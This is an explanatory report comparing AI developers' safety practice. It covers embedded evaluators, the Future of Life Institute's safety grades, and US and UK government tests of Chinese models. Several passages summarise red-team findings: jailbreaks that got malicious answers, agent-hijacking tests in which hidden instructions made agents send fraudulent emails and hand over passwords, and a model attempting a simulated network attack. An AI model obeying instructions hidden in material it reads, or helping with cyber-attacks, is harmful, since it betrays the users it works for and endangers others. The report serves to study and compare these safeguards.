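Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have more power than METR's staff, because a bank can't send them away and the regulator can order it to fix what they find. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports normally stay confidential.

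Six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees and even more AI agents do, so METR will have to choose what to examine. The limits on scope at OpenAI could matter more than the redactions, because readers can see that a report has been redacted but may never learn about a question the evaluators weren't allowed to ask. The arrangements also cover only companies that were willing to accept them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have announced nothing comparable.

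### Which remedies reach state projects

Almost all of these remedies apply to companies, and most stop where classified work begins.

| Remedy | Released models | Models used only inside a company | Classified state work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | Yes, if the company answers | Very little | No |
| Safety reports at release | Yes | No | No |
| Internal-risk summaries in California | Not their purpose | Yes, but only the state sees them | No |
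| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Only through official channels |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, within the agreed scope | Not without a security clearance |

Neither the EU's AI Act, which has a military exemption, nor a Californian law can make the Pentagon disclose anything. American intelligence staff risk prison if they give classified information to a newspaper, but they can take an urgent concern to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, whose members can then question officials in private. This gives a democracy some check on its own projects, provided the committees have members or advisers who understand AI.

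None of this lets one country check another's secret project. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually dealt with a similar problem through a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and keep permanent watch outside one missile plant. Inspectors under an AI agreement could count chips in a data centre in much the same way, but they would also need to know what the chips were computing. A government would have to give them that information without exposing its models to theft, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to try.

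## Whether AI from less regulated countries is less safe

The AI developers that do best on two measures of safety are American, even though the United States has no general federal privacy law and requires little ethics review of AI research. One measure is a grade for what developers publish about their safety practice, and the other is whether released models' safeguards hold when outsiders attack them. The French company Mistral, which has to follow the GDPR, has the lowest grade for practice. If looser privacy and ethics rules made AI less safe, American developers should do badly and Mistral should do well.

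### Grades for safety practice

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used public evidence up to 3 June and questionnaire answers from the five companies that responded. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

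| Company | Country | Overall grade (score) | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in London | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
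| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The five American companies, counting Google DeepMind as American, average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Most of that gap comes from the top three American companies. The other two, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, slightly more than the Chinese companies.

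Four companies' grades fell between December and July, and only Meta's rose. Some of the change may come from the method, since the Future of Life Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI did not answer the questionnaire. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose to a B- from a C+ in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), even though the company had since dropped its pledge to pause. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

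The grades are low everywhere. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None had run a controlled experiment to test whether its flagship model in the index helps people cause serious harm.

The index also reflects the institute's campaign against superintelligence, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. But the reviewers set the grades, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American disclosure practices.

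### What Chinese developers have promised and published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's voluntary safety commitments, promising to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could do. AI Frontiers' October 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed and slightly expanded these promises in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part. It also says that no Chinese company had kept the promises it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Companies elsewhere had a mixed record too. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral.

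The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from researchers outside these companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They then tested models in seven areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They reported that no model had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The latest version of the tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also suggests ways to reduce the risks, but commercial developers do not have to use the framework, the tests or these measures.

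China also has no close equivalent of the British or American government bodies that test AI models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models.

Concordia AI fills part of that gap. In July it published the 2026 edition of its yearly report, *State of AI Safety in China*. It also runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* and later updates. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. The newsletter also noted some new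 caution at Chinese companies that autumn. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot AI limited the help its Kimi models give with cyber-attacks.

Chinese companies still publish few safety test results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis did not produce a figure for American companies, which publish reports on many of their major models but would also look worse in a count that included every small or old model.

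### American government tests of Chinese models

Testing a model shows what a malicious user could achieve with it more directly than reading what its developer publishes about its own practices. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan requires it.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. In this test, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American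 models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and handed over passwords.

CAISI's next two reports contain little about safety. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship, and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. In May 2026 it reported on the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it judged to be about eight months behind the best American models.

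In July 2026 CAISI tested safeguards again, this time on GLM-5.2, and the results were mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber-attacks, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten practical tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws. It answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

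The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test by the British and American governments. The testers told Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, a job with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

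A model's danger depends on its ability as well as its safeguards. K3 was less capable at cyber-attacks, but anyone who asked could use it for them. The American models were more capable, so they could do more damage if their safeguards failed or their weights were stolen. Moonshot later added limits on cyber-attacks, so the K3 result may be out of date.

### Whether the tester is neutral

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. When it released the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Part of CAISI's job is to help secure American leadership in AI. It chooses which models to test and which dangers to look for, and its political test checks only for Communist Party talking points.

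There are some reasons to trust the results anyway. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released. CAISI chose its ability tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it knew the results. Britain helped test Kimi K3, though it is an American ally and so only partly independent.

Other testers have found similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose safeguards CAISI had not covered. The researchers tried to get the model to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and terrorism, and called the results "stark". Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Moonshot began a review in September after researchers obtained dangerous instructions from its Kimi agents.

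The most convincing evidence comes from DeepSeek, which had no reason to make its own model look bad. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says that a separate risk control system deals with the problem, but Lingua Sinica still obtained dangerous instructions through DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running.

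Chinese testers have criticised Chinese models too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. So the weaknesses are probably real, even if American officials have a motive to publicise them. Their cause is harder to determine.

### What else could explain the gap

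At least seven Chinese developers now release capable models as open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank report. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. The American companies at the top of the index keep their best models on their own servers, where separate filters can check each request.

This also affected CAISI's comparison. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers with no added filters and tested the American models with theirs switched on. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights in 2025 too (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). This method is a fair test of what a criminal could do with each model, but a poor measure of how much care each developer took in training, because it compares a model alone with a model and its filters.

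Open release probably doesn't explain all of the 2025 result, however. DeepSeek's model answered 94 per cent of the malicious requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for it, but if it was one of four models that averaged 8 per cent, it can't have answered more than 32 per cent, even if the other three refused every request.

**Age.** Safeguards are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Chinese developers that are eight months behind in ability could be behind in safeguards for the same reasons. But age cannot explain the gap between R1-0528 and Opus 4, which came out within a week of each other in May 2025.

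**Money and computing power.** Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, far less than the leading American developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says several people at a Chinese AI conference in July 2026 argued that American chip restrictions could make models less safe by leaving companies with fewer resources for testing. These people wanted the restrictions lifted, but testing does use chips that a company could sell access to. Independent researchers are also short of funds. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this partly to Chinese charity law, which makes it difficult to fund organisations outside state supervision. Money is not enough by itself, because Meta and Alibaba have plenty and score poorly.

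Lingua Sinica points out that China trails the United States on a basic safety problem despite regulating AI more heavily. The most likely reason is that Chinese law mostly has other aims. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, explains that China's pre-launch filing system is meant to monitor how public models affect public debate and social stability. The system records families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and regulators may not see a new version.

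Asia Society found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the law. If so, they will work hardest on political content and much less on biological weapons. National rules would then be affecting safety, but not because privacy or ethics rules are loose. A stricter privacy law would not change this, but a duty to test for severe harm might.

Chinese companies may do safety work that they don't publish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

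The index's grades seem to depend heavily on disclosure. When the letter grades are converted to points, American companies lead Chinese ones by about 1.8 in risk assessment, where reviewers rely heavily on what a company reveals about its testing. The lead is only about 0.1 in current harms, where part of the evidence comes from benchmarks that outsiders can run, and Z.ai and Alibaba both did better there than Meta and xAI. However, the current harms grade also counts lawsuits and reported incidents, which biases it against American companies because they have more users who can sue and more reporters watching them.

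### Differences within one country

Anthropic and xAI work under the same federal law, and California's SB 53 covers both. Yet their scores on the index are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in its framework that tied dangerous test results to release decisions. In July 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that Musk's SpaceXAI might have broken California law by launching Grok 4.5 without the required transparency report (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

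Chinese companies also differ from one another. In DeepSeek's own comparison, its model was easier to jailbreak than Alibaba's, although both companies answer to the same regulators.

An outsider can still infer something about a company's safety score from its nationality. No Chinese company scored above a D-. Of the 56 possible groups of three among the eight American and Chinese companies, only two have a lower average score than the three Chinese companies. Country accounts for about 43 per cent of the variation in the eight companies' scores, but that share includes the effects of everything besides regulation that differs between the two countries, such as money, chips, open release and habits of disclosure. Mistral is subject to the strictest privacy law of any of the companies and has the lowest score. One company can't prove that strict privacy law fails to help, but Mistral's result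 is the opposite of what we would expect if the race-to-the-bottom argument were right.

### What a fair test would need

To measure the effect of a privacy or ethics rule, researchers would have to follow similar developers before and after the rule changed for only some of them. Demirer and colleagues did something like this when they compared European and American companies' use of data around the start of the GDPR. To compare the safety of AI models, testers would have to run the same attacks on models of similar age and ability, with the same kinds of safeguards switched on, and ideally without knowing who had built each model. They would also need to see private test records, because a developer may test its models carefully without publishing the results.

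The measure of safety would have to exclude privacy. The index counts protection of users' data among its indicators of current harms, so a strict privacy law could raise a company's grade without making its models less useful to someone building a weapon.

There are also too few frontier developers for a simple comparison. The American companies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8. If scores varied that much everywhere, researchers would need about 40 developers under strict rules and 40 under loose ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a grade. Following the same companies over time would reduce that number, but most large developers sell in Europe and so must already follow the GDPR there.

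No published study appears to meet these conditions. The Future of Life Institute and CAISI did not set out to measure the effect of privacy or ethics rules, and neither compared developers before and after such a rule changed. Japan's new exemption from consent will give researchers a clear date for a before-and-after comparison, but Japan has few frontier developers. China's pilot programme for AI ethics review may be more useful because it covers only some provinces, so researchers could compare developers inside and outside them. They would first have to check how officials chose the provinces, since those with the most AI companies may also have had the most careful companies before the pilot began.
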